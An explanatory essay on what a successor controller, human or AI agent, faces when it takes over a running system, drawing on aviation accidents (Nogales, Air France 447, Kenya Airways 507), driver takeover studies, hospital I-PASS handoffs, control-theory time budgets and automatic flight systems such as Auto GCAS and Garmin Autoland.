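# What an AI agent should do when it takes control of a system already in motion

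## What a handover is, and why doing nothing is a choice

A handover is the transfer of control over a running system from one controller, human or machine, to another. Pilots pass aircraft to autopilots, doctors pass patients to the next shift, and companies now give AI agents control of things like a web service with a fault or a task that another program left half finished. The agent did not choose the starting state, and the system keeps changing while the agent works out what is going on. The agent has good reason to wait and look before it acts, but while it waits, the system is still responding to some command or to the lack of one.

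An accident in Arizona shows how a handover can go wrong. On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft, was flying a night mission for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot sat in a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for working its camera. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever set the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

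The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) that the first console then froze, and the pilot moved control to the second. The checklist required him to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). Nobody had touched the second console's lever, which was in its middle position. When that console took control, the lever's position cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

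The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display showed no engine data, and the same warning tone sounded for every fault. At some point he phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The aircraft, now on battery power, shut down its satellite link and its transponder. The pilot then sent it to its lost-link profile, a programmed route that it flies alone until contact returns. It began the route. Without engine power, it sank below radio line of sight and crashed near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house. No one on the ground was hurt. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. A Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft in July 2004, after a similar switch of consoles cut its fuel.

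### What the successor may lack

A controller is whatever determines the commands a system receives, such as a person, a program, or a panel of levers. The state is the set of quantities that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. For an aircraft, it includes position, speed, attitude and engine condition. The predecessor is the controller that gives up control, and the successor is the one that receives it. At Nogales, the same man was at the controls before and after the transfer, and he wanted the same thing throughout. The transfer changed only the console and, as a result, which lever positions counted as commands.

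Changing controllers can itself disturb a system. Engineers call this disturbance a transient and have standard ways to make the transfer smooth. A proposal made after the accident would block any transfer between the consoles while their levers are in different positions.

*When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found that they use "handover" and "take-over" inconsistently, sometimes as synonyms. It proposes keeping "handover" for giving control and "take-over" for receiving it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) notes that "handover" covers the whole exchange in aviation and medicine. This wider sense is the useful one when the successor may be a person or a machine.

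The Nogales pilot did not know the full state of the aircraft. He could see that it was losing height but not that a closed valve was the cause. A successor may also be able to act before it properly understands the state. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a taxonomy of handovers in cars, distinguishes "sufficient" control, in which the driver can steer and manage speed, from "full" control, in which the driver also understands the situation.

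Even a complete reading of the system's state doesn't show what the predecessor was trying to do. The driver of a car that slows on an open road may be looking for an address or may have just seen a deer. The remedy is a handover note, in which the predecessor passes on information about state, intentions and open conditions. Critch and Krueger compare the problem to a company whose key employee leaves without warning. Her instructions help only if they make sense to colleagues who have less context than she had.

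Commands may also be in progress when control changes hands, leaving a valve half closed or a file half written. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 AI agent systems and identified interruption and takeover by the user as one of six common design patterns. They leave open whether the system should abort the step under way, finish it, or roll it back afterwards. Designers of embedded controllers face a small version of this problem when a control calculation overruns its deadline. They can kill the late calculation or let it run into the next period. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) adds that they also need a rule for what the motor or valve receives in the meantime.

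Finally, a successor may lack time. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that trouble arises whenever two operators act together on very different time scales, no matter which is faster. Critch and Krueger cite this warning when discussing how an AI system should give up control.

### Four meanings of "do nothing"

The default action is what the successor does before it understands the situation or when it cannot decide. People often call this "doing nothing", which can mean any of four things. With zero output, the successor sends no command. With hold, it repeats the predecessor's last command or keeps the present setting. With continue, it follows the predecessor's plan or control rule, so its commands keep changing as the system does. With fallback, it carries out a manoeuvre that someone prepared in advance to bring the system to a state they consider safe.

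A car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) around a left-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres when its driver suddenly stops driving. With zero output, no one holds the wheel or presses the pedals, so the front wheels tend to straighten and the car heads for the outside of the bend. Once it is travelling straight, it drifts off its line by roughly s²/(2R), where s is the distance travelled and R is the bend's radius, which gives one metre after one second and four metres after two. With hold, the wheel stays at the same angle, which works well until the road straightens and the car drifts to the inside at the same rate. A successor that continues will follow the lane through the bend and out of it at the speed the driver had chosen, which is fine unless the driver was about to brake for a queue around the corner. A fallback might brake to a stop in the lane, and how safe that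 is depends on who is behind.

So the default that looks most passive can be the first to put the car off the road. Critch and Krueger likewise argue that shutting down an AI system that controls a car or an aircraft may be extremely unsafe if shutdown means that the system stops exerting control. They treat shutdown as a kind of handover, and suggest defining safe shutdown as entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely.

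At Nogales, no one moved the lever on the second console, but its resting position was itself a command, so the result was neither zero output nor hold. Whether leaving a control untouched counts as doing nothing therefore depends on what the system does with the control's signal.

Control engineers have compared zero output and hold for machines that receive their commands over an unreliable network. When a command goes missing, the motor or valve can apply zero or hold the last value. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, worked out the best controller for each strategy and found that neither is always better, even for a system with one variable. Intuition favours hold, since the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago. But in one of his examples, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step if nothing corrects it,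 and strong commands carry no penalty. If half the commands go missing, his formulas give a total penalty of about 3.6 for zero output and 8.2 for hold, because after two or more losses in a row, hold keeps pushing when the push is no longer right, and the system overshoots. Hold can do better where strong commands are heavily penalised and losses are rare, because the best commands are then small and change slowly.

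Schenato also remarks that earlier researchers seem to have assumed zero output mainly because it simplifies the equations. His comparison only partly applies to a handover. In his model, a new command always arrives eventually from a controller that knows the state, whereas a confused successor may send no commands for a long time.

To continue through such a gap, a machine needs its predecessor's plan as well as the last command. *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot* (2018) shows how this can work on a robot that falls over without constant correction. The remote controller predicts the robot's next few states and sends a list of future commands with each message. When a message fails to arrive, the robot uses the next command from the latest list it received. In a trial, the robot lost three control messages and stayed upright. However, the list can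 run out, and its commands may be wrong if the predictions are inaccurate.

A fallback works only under certain conditions. The Predator's lost-link route depended on a working engine, so with the engine stopped, the aircraft began the manoeuvre correctly but could not complete it. Even with the engine running, if contact never returned, the aircraft would fly its loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The NTSB recommended a route that would end in a safe zone for a crash landing.

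### The recoverable set and the time budget

A small calculation shows how long a successor can afford to think. Let x be the distance of a system from where it should be, and let it obey

dx/dt = a·x + u,

where u is the command and a is a positive growth rate. Without correction a deviation feeds itself, as the tilt of a broom does when someone balances it on a palm. The controller has limited strength, so u must lie between −U and U.

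Suppose x is positive. The strongest correction is u = −U, which gives dx/dt = a·x − U, so the deviation shrinks only if x is below U/a. Above U/a, x grows even at full effort, and at exactly U/a the controller can only hold it constant. The same argument applies when x is negative, so the system is recoverable only while |x| < U/a. This range is its recoverable set, meaning the states from which some available sequence of actions still avoids harm.

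A stronger controller can stabilise an unstable system from more starting points, but not from all of them. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a theorem to this effect for a one-variable system. A controller can stabilise the system from any starting point if the size of its commands is unlimited, but with any finite limit, it will fail from some starting points if the system is unstable.

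Under zero output the deviation grows as x(t) = x0·e^(a·t), where x0 is its size at the handover. Setting this equal to U/a and solving for t gives the time budget, which is how long the successor can wait before the system leaves the recoverable set:

T = (1/a)·ln(U/(a·x0)).

Suppose a = 2 per second, U = 1 and x0 = 0.05. The edge of the recoverable set is at 0.5, ten times the starting deviation, and without correction x reaches it at T = ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. If the successor takes 1.5 seconds to diagnose the problem, x will be about 1.0, twice the limit, and full correction will fail even if the diagnosis is perfect.

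The logarithm makes this hard to fix. Doubling the controller's strength adds only 0.35 seconds, for a budget of 1.498 seconds, which is still just too short. Halving the initial deviation adds the same amount. Halving the growth rate helps far more, extending the budget to about 3 seconds. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) observes that most of the dangerous applications of automatic control involve unstable systems that diverge too violently for manual control.

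The budget also depends on the default. Suppose the predecessor used the rule u = −4x, so its last command was −0.2, and the machine has a clamp that can lock it at x = 0.

| Default | Command after the handover | x after 1.5 seconds | Leaves the recoverable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero output | 0 | 1.00 | After 1.15 seconds |
| Hold | −0.2 throughout | −0.90 | After 1.24 seconds, on the other side |
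| Continue | −4x, updated constantly | 0.0025 | Never |
| Fallback | −1 until x = 0, then clamp | 0 | Never, if the clamp works |

Hold brings x to zero in about a third of a second, but the same command then drives the system out on the far side. This happens less than a tenth of a second later than zero output would have lost it. Continuing works only if the successor can measure x, so the rule is useless if the handover happened because the sensor failed.

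Changing the sign of the growth term gives dx/dt = −2x + u, a system that settles by itself. Under zero output, a deviation of 0.05 falls to 0.0025 in 1.5 seconds, and no deviation is too large to recover from. Even a stale command of −0.2 only leaves the system resting at −0.1, slightly off target. Waiting reduces accuracy only a little, so a successor can take all the time it needs to understand what it has received. But it may not know at the outset which kind of system it has.

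### Planned, requested and forced handovers

How much of the time budget remains at the transfer depends a good deal on how the handover came about. In a planned handover, both sides know in advance and can prepare. In a requested handover, one side asks and the other has some chance to prepare or refuse. In a forced handover, the predecessor cannot continue or has already stopped, and the successor has to start from whatever it finds. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* similarly distinguishes scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers.

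A forced handover can sometimes become a planned one if the predecessor sees it coming. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose that a car run a planner ahead of its driving to look for situations the car could not handle reliably. The car could then warn the driver well before a hazard such as a construction zone, or avoid the handover by finding another course of action. They describe a design and a plan for a study, but report no results from drivers.

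Who starts the handover matters too. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, classify transfers between driver and car by who initiates them, who has control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. They argue that an agent that takes control on its own initiative is usually ready for it, and that the danger lies in transfers where one agent passes control to another that did not ask for it. That seems right as a tendency, but the pilot at Nogales chose the moment of the switch himself and was still unprepared.

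What is likely to go missing depends on who is handing over to whom. When a human hands over to a machine, the machine may read the instruments at once, but the human's intentions are often not written down. When a machine hands over to a human, the human may have been focused on something else and has to rebuild their understanding of the situation. Two machines can in principle copy data to each other exactly, but this helps only if the data means the same thing on both, which was not the case with the two condition levers.

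Some systems allow control to be transferred in both directions throughout a task. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin built a robot whose operator and software could each switch between manual and autonomous driving. In simulation, this improved navigation compared with letting only the operator switch. With a physical robot, one of the two main difficulties was conflict between the operator and the software over which should have control.

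The opposite failure is a gap in which nobody has control. Lu and colleagues describe a car in which neither driver nor automation is steering, or neither is managing the speed, and they don't count this as a driving state. A driver can cause the gap just by not answering a request to take over. If the automation then disengages on schedule, the car receives no control input. Maggi and colleagues expect the automation to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre instead, so the predecessor, here the automation, has to keep enough control and enough of the time budget to complete a fallback.

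## What happens when people take over: drivers, pilots and hospital shifts

Researchers have studied human handovers most closely in cars. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself along a motorway until it meets something it cannot handle, then sounds an alarm for the driver to take over. The takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. The time budget has to cover this delay and the manoeuvre that follows.

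### How quickly drivers respond

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared giving drivers five or seven seconds' warning to take over. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h, gave them a distracting task on a screen, and told them the automation was flawless. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the alarm sounded. Another 17 people came upon the same crash while driving manually, with no alarm.

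Drivers with five seconds' warning first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds' warning, these times rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds, so drivers used part of the extra time before acting. A car travelling at 120 km/h that brakes firmly, at 8 metres per second squared, stops in about 69 metres, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A driver with five seconds' warning can therefore start braking up to 2.9 seconds after the alarm and still stop in time, so those who braked had, on average, less than a second to spare.

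Drivers who took over also drove more roughly than manual drivers. With five seconds' warning, their strongest acceleration in any direction averaged 6.81 metres per second squared, compared with 2.89 for manual drivers. With seven seconds it averaged 5.67, still about twice the manual figure for five seconds. Few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have caused another crash by hitting a car in their blind spot.

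Gold and colleagues think many drivers braked to gain time to decide. If so, braking served as a default action while they decided. The groups were small, with only five manual drivers left in the five-second comparison after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. The experiment is stronger evidence that inattention worsens drivers' responses than that two extra seconds of warning improve them.

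*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' average takeover times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In comparisons within the same experiment, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds on average, and holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. Age made no consistent difference.

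Takeover time is therefore partly a choice. Drivers who have a minute may finish what they are doing first, so their times don't show how fast they could have been. An average also hides the slowest drivers. In an experiment described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers, and that the combined studies measured how quickly drivers took over rather than how well.

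For this reason, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, argue against giving every driver the same warning time. They reviewed 100 articles and propose that the car predict how long each driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. From the warning times recommended in earlier studies, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

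That 6-second buffer is a weak guide for designers, or for regulators who set minimum warning times. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the figure partly reflects what researchers chose to test. Liang and colleagues also hypothesize that very long warnings would make handovers worse, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm, but they leave this for others to measure. Simulator results may also be misleading, since the 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds, probably in part because trained test drivers were watching the road.

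### When the driver is really in control

A driver who takes over from automation can start steering long before steering well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a simulator during the first minute after the automation switched off. In one drive it switched off after every six minutes of automated driving, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

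In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds. They then made many more, and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre. A successor that counts as having taken over after three seconds may need ten times as long to control the system properly.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers do better when they expect the handover, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the delay. The second system handed control only to people who were looking away, so the comparison does not separate the effect of surprise from that of inattention. The difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was also not statistically significant.

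### Being out of the loop

Researchers describe a person in this position as "out of the loop". A driver who is steering gets constant feedback, because each correction shows how the car responds and informs the next one. When automation steers, the driver loses this feedback and usually looks at the road less. Their understanding of the situation goes out of date, and when the alarm sounds they have to rebuild it while also acting on it.

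The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the rare, difficult moments but takes away the routine work that kept up their skills. She also observed that operators who ran industrial processes by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

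In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people solve navigation problems with different amounts of help from a simulated expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions. They had perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood it less well, which suggests that watching a display is not enough to keep someone ready to take over.

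Drivers may also misunderstand the automation itself. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 owners of partly automated cars. One said that his car would try to stop at the crest of a hill, and concluded that it couldn't see the road on the other side. He may be right, but drivers have few ways to check such theories, which they use to decide when the car will need help.

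### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust.

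The aircraft had been flying steadily, with its nose about 2.5 degrees above the horizon, but now it began to roll to the right. The engines were also producing too little power for level flight, which needed a fan speed of 95% on the cockpit scale. They were at 84% because the crew had just selected a lower speed and the automation was still slowing the aircraft down. The flight controls had switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

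| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One copilot takes the controls, moving his stick left and back, which raises the nose |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 18 | The aircraft is climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute |
| 31 | The left speed display is valid again and reads 223 knots |
| 44 | The copilot has lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, after reaching 11 |
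| 46 | The stall warning sounds continuously; the copilot applies full thrust and raises the nose again |
| About 60 | Speed is down to 185 knots |

No one knows for certain why he kept raising the nose. BEA suggests he may have feared flying too fast, and may have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared and then returned in a different mode, set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither copilot mentioned the change. If he thought the bars would keep him at cruising altitude, he made the same kind of mistake as the pilot at Nogales did with his lever.

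The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute but was still near the altitude at which he had left it. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning stopped as he came in, because the speed readings had become invalid. When one of them later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The captain never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

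The crew would almost certainly have been safer leaving pitch and thrust alone for the first half minute, provided that someone corrected the roll. Suppose the aircraft's drag was one-eighteenth of its weight, which is reasonable for an airliner in cruise, and the engines supplied a third less thrust than it needed. In level flight, it would have slowed by about 0.18 metres per second every second, which would have taken about 6 knots off the displayed speed over 30 seconds. The real aircraft lost about 50 knots in that time, mainly because climbing turned its speed into height.

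Waiting would also have given the instruments time to recover. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The other copilot tried to help by switching the flying pilot's display, on the right, to a different data source. The original source was about to recover, so the change kept the wrong speed on that display for longer.

Leaving the controls alone would not have been safe for long. The thrust setting suited an aircraft that was slowing down, so holding it in level flight would have let the aircraft keep losing speed. Sending no commands would have left the roll uncorrected, and continuing as the autopilot had done required airspeed data, which was missing. The best default was therefore to keep the wings level, hold the nose near its cruising position, and set the engines to the power that level flight normally needs.

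Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which recommended switching off the flight director, but the crew never began it. Both copilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the previous year. But AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller.

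### Handovers between hospital shifts

Hospital doctors, unlike the copilots, usually have time to talk before control changes hands. At the end of a shift, a doctor hands over patients whom the next doctor may never have met. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested a standard format for this conversation at nine children's hospitals in North America.

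The format, called I-PASS, covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and a synthesis by the receiver. The contingency plans cover what might go wrong and what the incoming doctor should do about it. For the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding. The hospitals also trained their doctors, observed handovers and gave feedback, and changed the written handover document.

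Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

Every hospital adopted the programme, so the researchers could compare only earlier patients with later ones. Other improvements in care might explain part of the drop. But harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier or the reviewers more lenient. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Because the hospitals introduced the format, training and feedback together, nobody can tell how much the format achieved by itself.

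Later studies mostly support the programme, though the evidence on harm is weaker. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments* (2023), Starmer and colleagues extended it to 32 hospitals, and doctors' own reports of harm related to handovers fell by 47%. This was again a comparison of results before and after the change. Parent and colleagues used a stronger design in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), introducing a version of I-PASS to eight intensive care units in random order. Doctors were less likely to say that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but patients did not leave hospital sooner.

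### Which of these problems a machine would share

Missing context should be as much of a problem for a machine as for a person. A program taking over from the Airbus's automation could read the 84% fan speed instantly, but that number alone wouldn't show that the aircraft was still slowing down. The program would also need the recent commands and the reason for them. A doctor or an AI model can supply this kind of context in a structured note, if there is time to write one and it is clear beforehand what the successor will need.

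A machine can also misread a mode. If it assumes that the flight director is holding altitude when the director is actually commanding a climb, it will follow the wrong instruction, as the copilot may have done. Faster computation also can't make up for a blocked probe. The Airbus's autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable airspeed readings, and a successor using the same probes would have needed other evidence, such as pitch and engine power, to fly safely.

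Slow reactions are less inevitable for software than for people. Software doesn't get bored or distracted by a phone, and it can follow a system continuously before taking over if its designers give it the data. A simple control program can respond in milliseconds, but an AI agent that reasons at length before each action may take many seconds, which can be too long for a fast-moving system.

Surprise affects people in ways it need not affect a machine. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and BEA thinks the noise impaired the crew's response. A program can read several alarms at once without being startled. It also doesn't lose skills through disuse, as Bainbridge feared people would, but it may never have learned them. If its training covered only ordinary cruising flight, it could be as unprepared for that night's handover as the two copilots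 were.

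## Aircraft: engaging an autopilot in flight and taking control from a pilot

On Air France 447, control passed from an autopilot to two pilots. On nearly every airline flight, a pilot hands control to the autopilot by pressing a button, usually within minutes of take-off. Designers have had decades to work out what the autopilot should do first when it takes over. They have also built systems that take control from a pilot who has not asked for help.

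### What an autopilot does when a pilot switches it on

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls through small motors called servos. It usually follows the flight director, the software that controls the guidance bars that may have misled the Air France copilot. The autopilot's first action therefore depends on whether the flight director is already running.

When a pilot engages the autopilot with the flight director off, it holds the aircraft's current attitude (its pitch and bank), according to *Basic Autopilot Operation* (2026), part of a manual from the cockpit electronics maker Garmin. If the flight director is on, the autopilot smoothly pitches and rolls the aircraft to match the guidance, and keeps the modes the pilot has already selected. So the autopilot defaults to hold unless it has guidance to continue following. To hold the attitude, it keeps adjusting the controls, so a gust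 does not tip the aircraft over as it might if the controls were locked in place.

Holding the current attitude also has limits. According to Garmin's *Roll Hold Mode (ROL)* (2026), the system levels the wings if the bank is under 6°, keeps a bank of 6° to 30°, and reduces anything steeper to 30°. These thresholds are a guess about what the pilot wanted, since a bank of 3° is probably accidental and one of 20° is probably a deliberate turn. The pilot still has to choose a heading, because an aircraft holding a 20° bank at 120 knots flies a full circle in less than two minutes.

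The guess about what the pilot wants changes if roll hold starts because of a fault. Garmin's *GFC 700 Automatic Flight Control System* explains that when a mode loses sensor data it needs, the flight director reverts to its default mode. Roll hold then levels the wings. A pilot who engages the autopilot in a turn presumably wants to keep turning, but nobody chose the bank angle that remains when a sensor fails. If the attitude data fail too, the autopilot disengages because it can no longer measure the angle it would have to hold.

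The autopilot must also take over the force on the controls. If a pilot has been pushing on the column to keep the nose down, a servo has to supply that push as soon as the pilot lets go. Garmin's *Autopilot, Yaw Damper, and Automatic Trim Operation* describes how the automatic trim then adjusts the aircraft to relieve the servo's sustained effort. Without trim, the nose would jump when the autopilot later disengaged and the servo stopped pushing.

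The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits such jolts on airliners. Under its regulations (eCFR), engaging an autopilot or switching its mode may cause no more than a "minor transient", which the FAA defines as a disturbance that does not significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can easily handle.

In some situations, a pilot should not engage an autopilot. US operating rules set minimum altitudes for using one because a fault near the ground leaves little time to correct it. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* discusses these minimums. An autopilot may also fail to engage while a pilot is pressing on the controls, as probably happened on Kenya Airways flight 507.

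### Kenya Airways 507

Just after midnight on 5 May 2007, a Kenya Airways Boeing 737-800 took off from Douala, Cameroon, on a dark night with thunderstorms nearby. *Beyond Redemption* (Lacagnina, 2010) reconstructs the flight from the official inquiry's report. The aircraft tended to roll slightly to the right. The captain corrected this by hand until about 1,000 feet, when both pilots stopped moving the controls. They were probably studying the storms on the weather radar.

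At 1,600 feet, with the aircraft in an 11° right bank, the captain said "OK, command", the call for engaging the autopilot. Flight data show that one of the pilots pressed the button. The autopilot stayed off, probably because someone was pushing forward on a control column at the same time. The first officer should have checked that it had engaged, but he said nothing, and neither pilot noticed the display showing that it was off.

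Nobody was now flying the aircraft. As it turned past the selected heading, the flight director's bars moved left, showing the correction that an engaged autopilot would have made. The aircraft kept turning right, and its bank grew to 20°. The crew changed the selected heading twice, with no effect. According to the official report, the captain behaved as if the autopilot was flying. *B738, vicinity Douala Cameroon, 2007* notes, however, that investigators could not determine whether the pilots knew it was off.

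Then an automatic voice warned of the bank angle. A later Boeing simulation showed that a pilot who was not disoriented could easily have levelled the wings at this point. The captain turned the wheel right, left and right again. Four seconds after the warning, with the bank at 50°, he pressed the autopilot button once more.

This time the autopilot engaged. But the aircraft was so far from the flight director's guidance that the autopilot went into control wheel steering, a mode that did not follow the selected heading. It acted only to reduce the bank towards 30°. The captain apparently did not understand this response and went back to moving the controls, adding bursts of right rudder. The bank reached 90° eight seconds after he pressed the button. Eleven seconds later the aircraft hit a mangrove swamp, killing all 114 people on board.

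The failed engagement at 1,600 feet left a gap in control that was hard to notice because the predecessor had reason to think the handover had worked. A successor should therefore confirm that it has control before the predecessor lets go, much as the incoming doctor in I-PASS repeats the main points back. The 737 showed its status only on a display that neither pilot read. In the engagement at 50°, the autopilot did accept control, but in a mode that the captain had not asked for and did not recognise.

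### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

Aircraft in working order sometimes fly into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* calls this the leading cause of fatal military aircraft accidents. Warnings help only pilots who can respond to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters, takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

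Its designers ranked three requirements. The most important is to do no harm, so the system switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. The second is not to interfere. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's only purpose, because pilots turn off safety systems that keep interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected.

The rarity of these accidents also supports the order. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a version for light civil aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. They give a US rate of 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours of general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying. A system that intervened wrongly once every 1,000 hours would do so about 100 times for each fatal accident, even if all of those accidents were collisions it could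 prevent.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the prediction shows an imminent collision, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits to do this until there is only just enough time left to complete the manoeuvre.

How long it can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. At constant speed, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of

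(V²/g)·ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where V is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle, and n is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Suppose a jet is diving at 30° towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, so that it descends 100 metres every second. If it needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses 150 metres before it starts to pull. Pulling 5 g then costs another 134 metres, so the system can wait until 2.8 seconds before impact. At 2 g the pull-out takes 513 metres, and the system must act 6.6 seconds before impact, when a pilot might still be planning to pull up.

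Most certified civil autopilots command less than 2 g, but a late rescue may still be possible because slower aircraft can often turn away from terrain that they cannot climb over. The version of the system for these aircraft checks a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn as well as a straight climb. If it acts only when the last safe route is about to become unavailable, each extra route lets it wait longer. LeClair and colleagues report that early tests needed less g than engineers had expected once the system had several escape routes.

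Auto GCAS must also work in states where a normal autopilot would not engage. LeClair and colleagues argue that a steep bank, extreme pitch or unusual speed should not block activation, even if it makes recovery less likely. A poor chance of recovery is better than a certain crash. This reasoning does not apply to a normal autopilot, because a pilot is usually available to fly the aircraft instead.

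The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of Auto GCAS, refers to many documented saves without giving a number. It also reports that F-16s have had no accidents of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed. This is good evidence that Auto GCAS works on fighters. Each save is more likely to be real because the system triggers late, when a pilot who has not begun to recover has very little time left to do so.

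There is less evidence for the civil version. LeClair and colleagues describe 53 flights, totaling 61.3 hours, in which an experimental system avoided the ground in recreations of past crashes and rarely interrupted the pilots unnecessarily. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, and 61 hours is far too short to tell whether false activations happen once in 1,000 hours or once in 100,000.

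### Garmin Autoland: taking over the rest of the flight

Auto GCAS gives control back to the pilot once the danger has passed, so it is little help if the pilot can no longer fly, for example after a heart attack. Garmin Autoland flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, its design was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

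Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button. According to the *Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2019) for one turboprop, it can also start by itself if level mode, an autopilot setting that returns the aircraft to level flight, stays on for two minutes, or if an emergency descent reaches 15,000 feet. Milder interventions come before Autoland. For example, Garmin explains that if the aircraft flies erratically for long enough, its stability protection hands over to level mode, and Autoland follows only if the pilot still does not respond.

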